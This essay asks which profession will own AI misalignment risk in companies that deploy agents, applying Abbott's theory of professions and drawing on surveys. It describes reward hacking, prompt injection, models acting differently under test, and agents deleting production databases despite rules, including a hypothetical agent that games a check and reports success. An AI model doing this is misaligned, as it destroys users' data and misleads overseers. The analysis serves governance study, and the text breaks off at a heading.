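# Which profession will own AI misalignment risk in organizations that deploy AI

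## What is misalignment risk, and what would it mean to own it?

Misalignment risk is the risk that an AI system does harm by pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers, operators or users did not intend. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about machines escaping human control, and for a long time the subject was left to researchers. It became a management problem when companies began to use agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. An agent with the password to a database can delete everything in it, while a chatbot that goes wrong only produces bad text. Someone in the company then has to notice the problem, decide what kind of problem it is, and respond. Security teams, machine learning engineers, trust and safety staff and risk officers can each argue that this work is theirs, but so far no profession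 has established its claim.

A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system, whether it built the model or bought access to it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes both organizations that use AI systems internally and those that build them into services for customers. A hospital that uses a scheduling agent it bought is a deployer, and so is an AI developer whose engineers delegate coding to its latest model.

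### What counts as misalignment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI system's propensity to act against people's intentions, values or norms. A single event can suggest such a tendency but hardly establish it. A system can become misaligned because people give it a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment the report describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, has the same cause. A system can also draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to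 the old place.

Misalignment can occur without malice or a dramatic outcome. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical examination of the case for AI catastrophe, grants that some misalignment in artificial agents would be unsurprising, but argues that the case for catastrophe requires misalignment in a much stronger sense. Organizations that deploy AI have to deal with the weaker kind whether or not they expect the stronger kind.

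Whose intentions count is less settled. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* uses a model with four parties (the AI system, the user, the developer and society) in which misalignment can occur between any two, such as when a system advances its developer's interests at the user's expense. An assistant that steers people towards its developer's paid products may be doing exactly what the developer wanted, but the company that bought it would still have reason to complain.

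### One deletion, four explanations

In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized distributor buys a coding agent and gives it the routine job of merging duplicate entries in the customer database until the nightly consistency check passes. On Friday evening the agent runs a command that deletes 6,000 customer records. The check passes, and the agent reports in the engineering channel that the merge is complete. On Monday a sales clerk cannot find the record of a customer who has been ordering for eleven years.

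Everyone at the distributor agrees on those facts, but they fit at least four explanations. The agent may have made an ordinary error, mistaking the live table for a test copy with a similar name, and its message may have been false because of the same mistake. The cause may have been misalignment. Training had rewarded the agent for passing checks, and deleting the records that blocked this check was the shortest way to pass it. It may have been misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Perhaps an employee who wanted some accounts gone before an audit worded the task so that the agent would purge them. Or an outsider may have taken over the agent through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a customer's support ticket that the agent read on the job and followed as if they came from the company.

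*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about far more capable systems, sorts cases like these by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse it is the user. In misalignment it is the AI system, which "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system did not know what its output would lead to. This test is hard to apply at the distributor because it depends on what the model "knew" on Friday evening, which a list of commands doesn't show. Shah and colleagues also use "know" very broadly, to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct, and they warn that their areas overlap.

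The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body for AI developers, instead groups poor instructions, prompt injection and compounding errors under "misaligned agent actions". On that usage, three of the distributor's four explanations count as misalignment, compared with one on Shah and colleagues' usage.

Further investigation can narrow down the cause. The record of what employees typed can help establish whether someone misused the agent, and a copy of everything the agent read can help establish whether there was a prompt injection. To tell error from misalignment, an engineer could rerun the job on a copy of the database with unmistakable table names. If the deletions stop, confusion looks like the cause. If they continue, the engineer could change the check so that deleting records no longer helps to pass it, and see whether the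 agent stops deleting them. This method is imperfect because models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

The effort is worth making because the remedies conflict. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, so a stronger model might help if the agent merely confused two tables. If the agent was gaming the check, a stronger model could make matters worse, because early evidence cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit behaviors that their training rewards by mistake. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) also argue, in *Misalignment or misuse?*, that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are concerned with future, generally intelligent systems,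 but the distributor faces a small version of the same problem, since an agent that follows instructions more faithfully will also follow a dishonest employee's instructions more faithfully.

Real deletions can also be hard to classify as error or misalignment. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent wiped the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the loss to a misinterpreted task, which would make it an error. But the company's founder, Jer Crane, stressed in remarks quoted by Futurism that PocketOS had configured explicit safety rules and that the agent deleted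 the data anyway, which sounds more like misalignment.

The "confession" in the Live Science headline does not settle the question, because a model will produce an account of its own conduct when asked, and that account may have little to do with what caused the conduct. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on all changes, and wrote that it had run unauthorized commands when its user questioned it. The same caution applies to that admission.

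A third case went down as a human failing. The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost two and a half years of course data to a coding agent, and OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) blames overreliance and insufficient safeguards. There is some basis for the difference. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces Grigorev's loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Grigorev himself wrote that he had relied on the agent too much. Still, PocketOS had also given an agent the means to delete its backups, and the summary of that entry does not mention safeguards. (Both summaries carry a label saying that AI generated them, so they are thin evidence of how any expert would classify the events.)

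### What the buyer of a model can see and change

The distributor's investigation will also be limited, however skilled its investigators are, because the distributor bought the agent and the supplier holds much of the evidence.

| | Company that buys access | Developer running its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, permissions and passwords | Sets them | Sets them |
| Log of commands run and files read | Can keep one | Can keep one |
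| The model's written reasoning | Often a summary, sometimes nothing | Full text |
| Weights (the numbers that determine the model's output) | No access | Can inspect them |
| Training data and rewards | No access | Has the records |
| The model's tendencies | Can reword instructions or change supplier | Can retrain |
| Timing of updates | Supplier decides, within the contract | Decides for itself |

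Companies that download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain, fall in between. They can inspect and retrain the model, but they usually lack the full history of its training.

The Frontier Model Forum makes developers responsible for the underlying model. Deployers can run the agent in a sealed-off environment, give it only the access the job needs, watch for odd behavior, check its inputs and outputs, and keep logs for later investigations. These controls are strong ways to limit damage. The safety rules at PocketOS were weaker because a model receives written rules as text, which it may or may not follow. An account without permission to delete anything would have prevented deletions whatever the model did. Deployers can therefore do much more to limit the consequences of misalignment than to address its causes.

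The distributor's control can also weaken without warning. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that the developer chose, maintains and may revise every feature of an AI system that a user deals with. The distributor might test an agent thoroughly in March and be running a somewhat different one in May.

Developers that deploy their own models are better placed, though less so than the table might suggest. Bengio and colleagues write that training is so complex that developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do. A developer can look inside the model that deleted the records and still be unsure why it did so.

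### The four occupations

Security teams control who can access which systems, watch for intrusions, fix known weaknesses and investigate incidents. They work under the chief information security officer (CISO), who commonly reports to the chief information officer or the chief executive. They normally define failure as a breach, in which someone gains or uses access without authority.

Machine learning engineers choose or train models, connect them to the company's software and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They report up through engineering, often to a chief technology officer. They consider a system to have failed when it performs worse in use than in testing.

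Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules of conduct for online services, and spend their days on user reports, abuse cases and appeals. Some teams report to product or operations, and others to legal or policy. They fail when abuse gets through and hurts someone, or when they punish a user who did nothing wrong. A distributor with no online community may not employ any trust and safety staff.

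Risk officers go from department to department asking what could go wrong, rank the risks and check that someone has put controls in place. The chief risk officer usually answers to the chief executive and to a committee of the board. Risk officers dread a loss larger than the board had agreed to accept, particularly from a risk that nobody was managing.

These habits affect what kind of failure each group expects. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) contrast the two kinds of work. Security work protects a system from attackers and plans for the worst case. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, and has mostly dealt with accidents and their probabilities. They observe that a fault might occur by accident once in a million times, but an attacker who controls the route to it might trigger it every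 time. Misalignment doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it doesn't require an attacker, yet an agent under pressure to pass a check may find the one-in-a-million route far more often than chance would.

### Four meanings of "own"

Suppose the distributor's chief executive asks who owns this risk. One answer is the person named in the risk register, the document where risk officers list each risk with its priority, plan and owner. Perhaps someone entered the head of data beside "AI agents". But naming an owner is easy, and the head of data may have no way to switch the agent off.

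Whoever the risk register names as the owner, engineering owns the risk in a more useful sense, because it pays for the agent and can revoke its passwords in a minute. The blame may still fall on the junior engineer who approved the agent's permissions, who had neither the owner's title nor the budget.

The last and least visible of the four senses comes from the sociologist Joseph Gusfield's *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of how Americans came to understand drinking and driving. In Gusfield's sense, people own a public problem when they have the power to shape how others define it. He distinguished this from causal responsibility (what brought the problem about) and political responsibility (who must do something about it). If people blame road deaths on drunk drivers, the work goes to police, courts and alcohol researchers, but if they blame unsafe cars or the lack of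 a bus home, it goes to car designers and transport planners. Gusfield was writing about legislatures, courts and the press, so applying the idea inside a company is an extension, though a fairly natural one.

After a run of outages at Amazon in early 2026, Nolan reports, internal documents seen by journalists at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was a user error which the company's systems had allowed to spread too far. Amazon may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell. The difference matters because the remedy for a user error is better training and tighter permissions for engineers, while a pattern of failures in AI-assisted changes calls for someone to oversee the AI.

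The distributor will make the same choice, probably without noticing, when it writes the first line of its incident report. If it describes the incident as an "unauthorized deletion", the security team opens a case. A "failed merge" goes to engineering, and a "loss of customer data" goes to the risk officer. Andrew Abbott's theory of professions begins with contests over this kind of wording. The head of data can stay listed in the register throughout these contests.

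## How does a profession take control of a new problem?

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott studied professions by looking at the work they fight over. Earlier sociologists had studied professions one at a time and asked how each had acquired its schools, licenses and code of ethics. Abbott calls a profession's recognized control over a kind of work its jurisdiction. Two professions can seldom have full control of the same work, so when one expands, competing professions have to share the work, give it up or find other work. New technology keeps these contests going because it weakens some professions' control of their work and creates work that no profession controls yet.

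Abbott argues that abstract knowledge sets a profession apart, because its members can use it to redefine a problem that another group used to handle. Licenses and ethics codes matter less in his theory, since beauticians have licenses and real estate agents have an ethics code. Medicine redefined alcoholism, hyperactivity in children and obesity in this way. People who saw a heavy drinker as a sinner sent for the clergy, and those who saw a public nuisance sent for the police. The idea of disease was general enough to cover heavy drinking too, and anyone who accepted that heavy drinking was a disease had a reason to send for a doctor.

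### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott breaks professional work into three acts. In diagnosis, the professional turns a confusing situation into a problem the profession knows, by deciding which facts belong to the case and matching them to one of the profession's own categories. Treatment is the remedy that goes with that category. Inference is the reasoning that leads from diagnosis to treatment when the right treatment isn't obvious.

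At the distributor whose coding agent deleted 6,000 customer records, a security analyst would probably ask which account ran the command, what permissions it had and whether any outside text had reached the agent. The analyst might diagnose excessive access and prescribe a more restricted account. An engineer would look at how the company had worded the task, what was needed to pass the nightly check and what the agent did on a second run, and might diagnose a badly specified goal and prescribe a better check. Either could close the case believing it was solved. The analyst may never have asked about the check, because few of the categories security teams use depend on it.

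The amount of inference a task needs affects how well a profession can defend it. If a task needs hardly any, someone can write rules for it and give it to cheaper staff. A review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, describes how library cataloguing went from an esoteric skill to clerical work in this way. But if every case needs fresh reasoning, the profession has trouble convincing outsiders that its successes come from knowledge and not luck. A profession can also define its subject too abstractly. If the definition covers everything, the profession has no better claim to a particular problem than anyone else.

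### Law, public opinion and the workplace

Professions claim control of a problem in three arenas. In law, they ask legislatures, courts or regulators for exclusive rights, such as the right to prescribe a drug. In public opinion, they want people to think of them when the problem comes up. In the workplace, they try to get the tasks, along with the budget and authority to carry them out.

McGregor's *A System Dynamics Approach to Jurisdictional Conflict*, a study of American doctors and chiropractors, adopts Abbott's idea that a profession needs one national association that outsiders can identify before it can make legal or public claims. The American Medical Association gained that position partly by tying hospital privileges and malpractice insurance to membership. Loosely organized occupations, however, can move into new tasks more easily.

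Professional boundaries that are clear in law tend to blur at work. The law may allow only doctors to prescribe, but on a night ward with one tired junior doctor, an experienced nurse may suggest the right dose and the doctor may sign for it. The nurse has then made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment without anyone breaking the law. This happens because the work has to get done, the official expert is often busy, and colleagues pick up a usable version of the expert's knowledge by watching. Employers also tend to care more about whether someone can do a job than about which diploma they hold.

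The number of available experts also shifts the boundary between professions. When a profession has too few members, others fill in for them, and when it has too many, it tries to take work back. McGregor describes how American doctors, who were in surplus in the early twentieth century, campaigned against midwives as dangerous and uneducated, although the data indicated otherwise. Newcomers who benefit only from a shortage have poor long-term prospects, because the established profession can train more people. They do better when the work has become too varied for the established profession's knowledge.

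### How contests end

Abbott uses the word settlement for the arrangement that ends a contest. The right-hand column applies his main types of settlement to the distributor.

| Settlement | Familiar example | Possible version at the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction: one profession controls the work | Lawyers arguing cases in court | Security investigates every agent failure and chooses the remedy |
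| Subordination: one profession directs another | Doctors and nurses | Engineers run the tests that security orders |
| Division of labor: each controls a separate part | Architects and structural engineers | Security handles prompt injection and engineering handles reward hacking |
| Advisory control: one profession comments on another's work | Psychiatrists advising a court | The risk officer comments on engineering's plans but cannot block them |
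| Division by client: professions do similar work for different people | Psychiatrists and social workers treating richer and poorer patients | Engineering looks after the warehouse's agents and security looks after the finance department's |

The theory is more useful for finding contests than for predicting who will win them. It has many variables, and the review of Abbott's book criticizes the lack of a formula for weighting them. Wrongful discharge, operational risk and privacy were all new problems for organizations and had no settled owner, and how experts took charge of each one gives some idea of which variables matter.

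### Wrongful discharge

For most of the twentieth century, American employers could fire most employees for any reason or none. Courts in many states then began to make exceptions. One exception, the implied contract theory, lets employees sue over a dismissal without good cause if the employer had in effect promised them job security, for example in a staff handbook.

In *Professional Construction of Law*, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992) used published cases in six states to estimate the legal risk to employers, then compared it with the risk described in personnel and law journals. The journals described a much larger threat than the cases showed.

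Published cases are an imperfect measure because they leave out disputes that employers quietly settled and may not reflect the cost of fighting the rest. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1989) gave employers such reasons to worry, including jurors' sympathy for people who had lost their jobs. But some of the advice overstated the law. *New Developments in Wrongful Discharge*, a management article, listed breach of contract among claims that "all carry unlimited compensatory and punitive damages", although American courts do not normally award punitive damages for breach of contract.

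The warnings also continued after good news for employers. In December 1988, California's supreme court ruled out punitive damages in a suit by a fired executive, Daniel Foley. In the Los Angeles Times' *Some Believe Ruling Will Actually Aid Fired Workers*, a lawyer for employers said that "the bottom drops out" of the market for lawyers who bring such cases. The same newspaper's *Roger H. Schnapp*, a piece about a lawyer who had defended hundreds of companies, reported the following year that lawyers and consultants were still telling companies large and small to be concerned. They had some grounds, because the ruling had also confirmed that many employees could sue over an implied promise, but they also had services to sell.

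Personnel staff and lawyers both benefited, mainly through what they wrote in journals. An employer who believed the journals would want someone to rewrite the handbook and someone to review dismissals. Any exaggeration may have been unintentional, since a lawyer who meets only employers in trouble could honestly overrate the danger of a lawsuit. Abbott's account of rivals fighting over work explains only part of this case, because the two occupations had little to fight about. Only lawyers could defend a suit, someone inside the company had to change its procedures, and both occupations had an interest in the problem being large.

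Their version of the problem left out how limited the risk was. It also shifted attention from whether a dismissal was fair to how well the company could defend it. Careful paperwork helps an employer in court whether or not the employee deserved to be dismissed.

### Operational risk

Banks have always lost money to fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. *The Invention of Operational Risk* (Power, 2003) traces how these losses became a single problem. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers, recommends how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. It already had rules for credit risk (borrowers who don't repay) and market risk (prices that move the wrong way). In 1999 it proposed reforms that came to include a separate capital requirement for operational risk, a term that had until then covered any risk outside those two categories.

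Power followed the committee's proposals and bankers' debate about them. He also looked at the annual reports of ten major banks, an unsystematic sample, and found only two that mentioned operational risk before 1998. The collapse of Barings bank in 1995, which people blamed on the trader Nick Leeson, became the standard example of an operational risk failure only in retrospect.

The banks objected to the charge. Their derivatives trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, tried and failed to get it removed from the first draft, according to *The human condition*, an article on the news site Risk.net. The committee did lower its benchmark for the charge from 20 to 12 percent of a bank's minimum capital. Meanwhile, people inside banks began to describe their existing work in the new terms. Internal auditors, who had ranked fairly low, gained influence, and in-house lawyers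 rebranded part of their advice as "legal risk" management. Power concludes that defining operational risk also requires asking who is "reinventing themselves" in its name.

The committee had created a job without settling which kind of expert should do it. Auditors tended to treat risk scores as rough guides for managers, while people trained in finance wanted models as rigorous as their market risk models. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, studied this disagreement through 75 interviews at two large banks, which she calls Fraser Bank and Goethebank, between 2001 and 2005, and another 53 at five more banks by 2010. She was interested in what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn calls boundary-work, the arguments experts use to mark off which work is theirs.

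At Fraser Bank, the risk department took over most financial risks from the treasury department by dismissing treasury's methods as less professional. It later estimated losses from tax and computer problems too. It combined the estimates into a figure for "economic capital", the amount the bank would need to survive a very bad year, and used that figure in judging each division's performance and pay.

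This victory took more than technical skill. When a new model assigned more capital to the bank's fastest-growing division, the division fought it for two years and won, and the head of the modeling team left the bank with his staff. His successor had a doctorate in physics and had worked in that division. His project produced a method that was close to the industry average and required no radical change from any division. It passed unanimously in November 2002.

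At Goethebank, by contrast, the director of operational risk was a career banker who saw no point in calculating a figure that would be "for sure completely wrong" when something really happened. He gathered reports of losses, wrote post-mortems and stayed close to the business units to hear about near misses. Senior risk officers there had less influence over performance targets than those at Fraser, but more over strategy. At a third bank, the chief risk officer handed operational risk to quality management, arguing that measuring it was like judging road safety by the death toll. All these banks faced the same international rules but divided the work differently, which supports Abbott's view that a legal settlement does not determine the workplace settlement.

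The measurers' definition was weakest for the most dangerous risks. Banks had plenty of data on small, frequent errors but very little on rare disasters like Barings, and Power found some evidence that banks built their models around the data they had. Business units also had a reason to hide a loss or file it under another heading, because reporting it could raise their capital charge. When the financial crisis came, risk officers at two of the banks Mikes studied could point out that strategic decisions had never been part of their work. One said he had not suggested the decisions that might have avoided the losses "because it's not my job".

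The modelers' success was temporary, although operational risk survived as a category. By 2016 the Basel Committee had decided that banks' own models were too complex and not comparable with one another, according to Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* The same source puts the fines that banks paid for misconduct from 2012 onward at more than $400 billion.

### Privacy

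American privacy law has long required companies to do little more than tell users what happens to their data and let them decide whether to go ahead. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers with a reputation as leaders in their field, in the United States and several European countries. The American officers treated legal rules as a minimum and said their job also involved keeping customers' trust and meeting changing expectations. They credited much of this broader role to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, whose enforcement actions had led some of their employers to create their posts.

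In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) examined how much of this reached the people who build products. He drew on interviews with forty technologists and lawyers, most of whom spoke anonymously. The lawyers, who worked at outside firms and wrote privacy policies for clients, almost all equated privacy with notice and choice. "Privacy is whatever the law says it is," one senior partner told him. Some engineers agreed, but many thought privacy meant encryption or keeping hackers out. Eleven people remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined their company, in one case in a five-minute video.

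The products reflected the engineers' version of privacy because the engineers built them. Few of them had ever discussed a design with a privacy officer. Google had a dedicated privacy team, but former employees said it worked like a separate department that approved products at the end and mostly wanted to know whether anyone could hack them. In Abbott's terms, the privacy officers had won recognition from their boards and peers but lost the contest for control in the workplace.

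They lost to engineers who were not competing with them. Many engineers thought privacy lay outside their job, and one programmer with "a thousand things to do" said privacy work didn't get done because the company's success did not depend on it. Abbott's theory is mainly about groups that want the work, so it explains less about a group that shapes the outcome while regarding the problem as someone else's.

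Both narrow definitions left out what a company itself does with the data. A company can securely encrypt a customer's location history, mention it in a notice that nobody reads, and still use it in ways the customer would hate. The first release of Pokémon Go, one of Waldman's examples, got full access to the Google accounts of players who signed in through Google, which its developers called an error.

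The real difference may be smaller than the two studies suggest. Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading privacy officers, who were describing their own work. Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees and warns against generalizing from his sample. The two groups may also have worked for different companies. Waldman is more pessimistic in *Designing Data-Extractive Technologies* (2021), where he argues that the industry got even employees who saw themselves as privacy advocates to help it collect data. If he is right, giving privacy officers more authority over engineers would help less than one might hope.

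### What it took to win

In all three cases, outsiders made the problem expensive before any profession took control of it. Courts allowed new lawsuits, the Basel Committee required banks to hold capital, and the Federal Trade Commission brought cases against companies. Professional writers could exaggerate the threat of a lawsuit, but only after the law had actually changed. Such pressure can also affect work inside companies. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into their products.

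The groups that took control also turned the new problem into work they already knew how to do. Personnel staff wrote procedures, Fraser's risk department calculated possible losses, and engineers encrypted data. This let them act quickly, but each group kept the part of the problem that fitted its existing skills, which explains much of what they left out. Somebody took charge in all of these cases, but outside pressure and a familiar routine may also have been present where nobody did. We therefore cannot conclude from these cases that the two are enough for a group to take control.

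Abstract knowledge mattered less than one would expect from Abbott's theory, which centers on it. It helped Fraser's risk department take work from treasury, but it did not protect the modeling team from a profitable division. At Goethebank, risk officers with simpler tools and more banking experience had more say in the largest decisions. The engineers who determined what privacy meant in practice had no theory of privacy.

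The cases differ most in whether the winners needed direct control over the work. Personnel staff and lawyers needed only to give advice, because employers feared being sued and wanted to be told what to do. Privacy officers also gave advice, but the engineers had deadlines to meet and little reason to fear ignoring it.

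## Who has been given the job so far?

Few companies mention misalignment in public, let alone say who handles it. Many have instead assigned AI governance, a broader job that includes deciding which AI systems the company may use, on what terms and under whose supervision. In several surveys, the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's computer systems, most often holds all or part of that job. In surveys of chief executives, privacy staff and the chief information security officers (CISOs) of small companies, other roles were most common. Laws and standards mostly call for companies to put somebody in charge but let them choose who.

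### Large and small companies

*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 514 CISOs by IANS, which sells security research, and the executive search firm Artico Search. The CISOs said which executive at their company was primarily accountable for AI governance.

| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO | CIO | Most common owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
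| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | CISO |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | CIO |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |

In each size group, between 15 and 19 percent said that no single executive was accountable.

The decline in the CISO's share is too steep to be sampling error. It is much less certain which role ranks first at the largest companies, because the chief AI officer's lead over the CIO there is only about three respondents. Size probably matters because small companies have few executives to choose from, while large ones can create a new post. A distributor with a security chief but no chief AI officer may give the work to the security chief simply because someone has to do it.

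Large companies have also created posts within security. Among companies with $10 billion or more in revenue, 65 percent have a head of AI security, although only 18 percent have made it a dedicated job and the rest combine it with another leadership role. Among companies under $1 billion, 44 percent have one, nearly always in a combined role. In Abbott's terms, this looks like a division of labor in which another executive governs AI and the security team secures it. The title doesn't establish who handles misalignment, because a head of AI security could work only on threats like prompt injection and stolen passwords and never examine why an agent deletes records to pass a check.

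These figures only partly match IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), published eight months earlier, which described CISOs as "emerging as leaders of AI governance across their organizations". That description fits the smaller companies in the October survey, but at the largest ones about one CISO in fourteen had the job. The AI questions were new in 2026, so there is no earlier data to show whether the CISO's share is rising or falling.

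### Different people, different questions

Other surveys went to different people or covered a different part of the job. WitnessAI, which sells AI security software, commissioned a Harris Poll of 300 senior American executives and presents the results in *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026). The consulting firm BCG surveyed nearly 2,400 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives. Schellman, which sells AI assessments, reports results in *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) but gives no sample size. *A Lack of AI Governance Leads to Additional Security Risks* (Sutherland, 2025) summarizes a report by Acuvity, an AI security company. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also ran a survey.

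| Survey | What the owner is responsible for | Leading answers | CISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schellman | Decisions to buy and adopt AI | CIO or head of IT 42%, chief data or AI officer 16%, chief executive 10% | Not given |
| BCG, chief executives only | Main decisions about AI | Chief executive, nearly three quarters | Not given |
| Acuvity, in Sutherland | AI security | CIO 29%, chief data officer 17%, infrastructure teams 15% | 14.5% |
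| WitnessAI | Managing and mitigating AI risk | CIO 30%, CISO 15%, shared 14% | 15% |
| WitnessAI | Liability when an agent causes financial or regulatory harm | CIO 26%, shared 18% | 6% |
| IAPP | AI governance | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17%, data governance 10% | Security not in the top four |

The gap between nearly three quarters of chief executives and Schellman's 10 percent partly reflects different decisions. A chief executive can commit the company to AI and leave the CIO to choose the products, and both can then call themselves the decision maker. People also tend to notice their own part in a decision. The share of chief executives who claimed the role had doubled in a year, and half of them believed their job depended on AI paying off, which gives them a reason to feel in charge.

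Privacy staff lead only in the survey run by their own association. Ashley Casovan, who directs the IAPP's AI governance center, conceded in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". The same article says that privacy has primary responsibility at 67 percent of companies, three times the figure on the IAPP's site, so the two figures probably measure different things. The CISOs' answers to IANS deserve more trust on this point, because if CISOs exaggerate their own importance, the true share at the largest companies is even lower than 7 percent.

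Acuvity's result is the most surprising because the CISO comes fourth for AI security, even though CISOs usually hold primary responsibility in other areas of security, as Sutherland notes. A possible reason is that companies bought AI as a productivity tool through the CIO's department, and that department kept responsibility for securing it. Schellman's purchasing figures would fit this explanation. Schellman objects to the arrangement because an executive who chose a tool has an incentive to rate its risks as low.

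WitnessAI asked executives separately who is responsible for managing AI risk and who is liable when an agent does harm. They named the CISO as "primarily responsible" more than twice as often as they named the CISO as primarily liable, while the CIO's share was nearly the same on both questions. This is comfortable for the CISO but perhaps leaves them in a weak position, since the person who expects to take the blame has a stronger reason to insist on a say.

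Answers also vary with seniority, but not consistently. In the WitnessAI survey, top executives were more likely than vice presidents to think someone in particular had the job: only 4 percent of them said that responsibility for AI risk was shared across roles, compared with 20 percent of vice presidents. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer that found nearly the opposite. Only 34 percent of top executives thought it was consistently clear who made decisions about AI, compared with 53 percent of board members and 57 percent of managers below the top level.

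Both reports explain their result by saying that people close to the work see the confusion. But WitnessAI says vice presidents are closest to the work, while Gerut says top executives are, so the explanation would have fitted either outcome. Pearl Meyer also had only 116 respondents across four groups. The two surveys do show that some managers may not know who officially has the job at their company.

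Some owners of AI risk may also have no formal approach to follow, and presumably many of them improvise. In a survey of chief executives by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, only 51 percent of companies had formalized their approach to AI risk (*Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?*, 2026).

### The closest anyone has come to asking about misalignment

None of these surveys included a question about misalignment. The closest question is in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good security practice. The survey's 228 respondents, all IT and security professionals, answered in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for controlling what agents can access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

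When asked who is responsible if an agent takes what Baron calls an "unintended or undesired action", 28 percent of respondents named security or IT, 25 percent development or engineering, and 18 percent the business or product owner. Another 9 percent said several teams share responsibility, 6 percent named the employee who started the task, and 15 percent did not know.

When asked who decides how agents log in and what they can access, 28 percent of respondents named security and 19 percent named IT, for a total of 47 percent, while 21 percent named engineering. The questions about access and behavior had different answer options, so the comparison is rough. Still, security and IT together seem much more likely to control an agent's access than its behavior, even in a survey answered entirely by security and IT people.

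The question covers far more than misalignment. The deletion of 6,000 customer records at the distributor was an undesired action whether the agent was confused, gaming the nightly check or following instructions planted in a support ticket. Baron's figures therefore suggest who would be called first, but they don't show whether that person would consider misalignment as a cause.

Many companies have had to make that judgment. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, another vendor. At 65 percent of their companies, an agent had acted outside its intended scope, and 29 percent reported a measurable effect on the organization. Slightly more than 46 percent could not easily produce a complete record of what an agent had done over the previous 30 days. Without that record,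 a company would struggle to tell an error from a prompt injection, whichever department was in charge.

### What companies put in writing

Surveys depend on what executives remember and choose to report. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what companies publish. They collected 539 public documents from the 100 largest listed companies in the world and 100 more drawn at random from the next 900. A language model sorted passages by whether they acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't say what it was doing about it.

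Two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged misalignment, and both develop general-purpose AI. The other eleven developers of general-purpose AI in that group did not mention misalignment, and neither did any of the 100 companies in the random sample. By comparison, 41 of the largest companies acknowledged discrimination by AI and 26 acknowledged loss of privacy.

Companies already employ someone to handle most of the risks they acknowledge most often. Lawyers and personnel staff deal with discrimination, security teams with cyberattacks, and privacy officers with personal data. This may be because existing departments write the annual reports, each about what it knows, or because these risks have already led to lawsuits and fines. Either way, if no department handles a risk, it is nobody's job to put it in the annual report.

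As Saeri and colleagues point out, a company can manage a risk without disclosing it, so a risk's omission from public documents is weak evidence about what happens inside the company. The sample also excluded several leading AI developers because they had no publicly traded shares.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts to rate responsibility for 24 risks, based on who ought to act on a risk, who has the skills and resources to do so, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. For most of the risks, they put the greatest responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. The paper argues that companies further down the supply chain would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. The experts rated kinds of organization, so a developer that accepts the responsibility still has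 to decide which of its employees will carry it.

### What AI developers have promised

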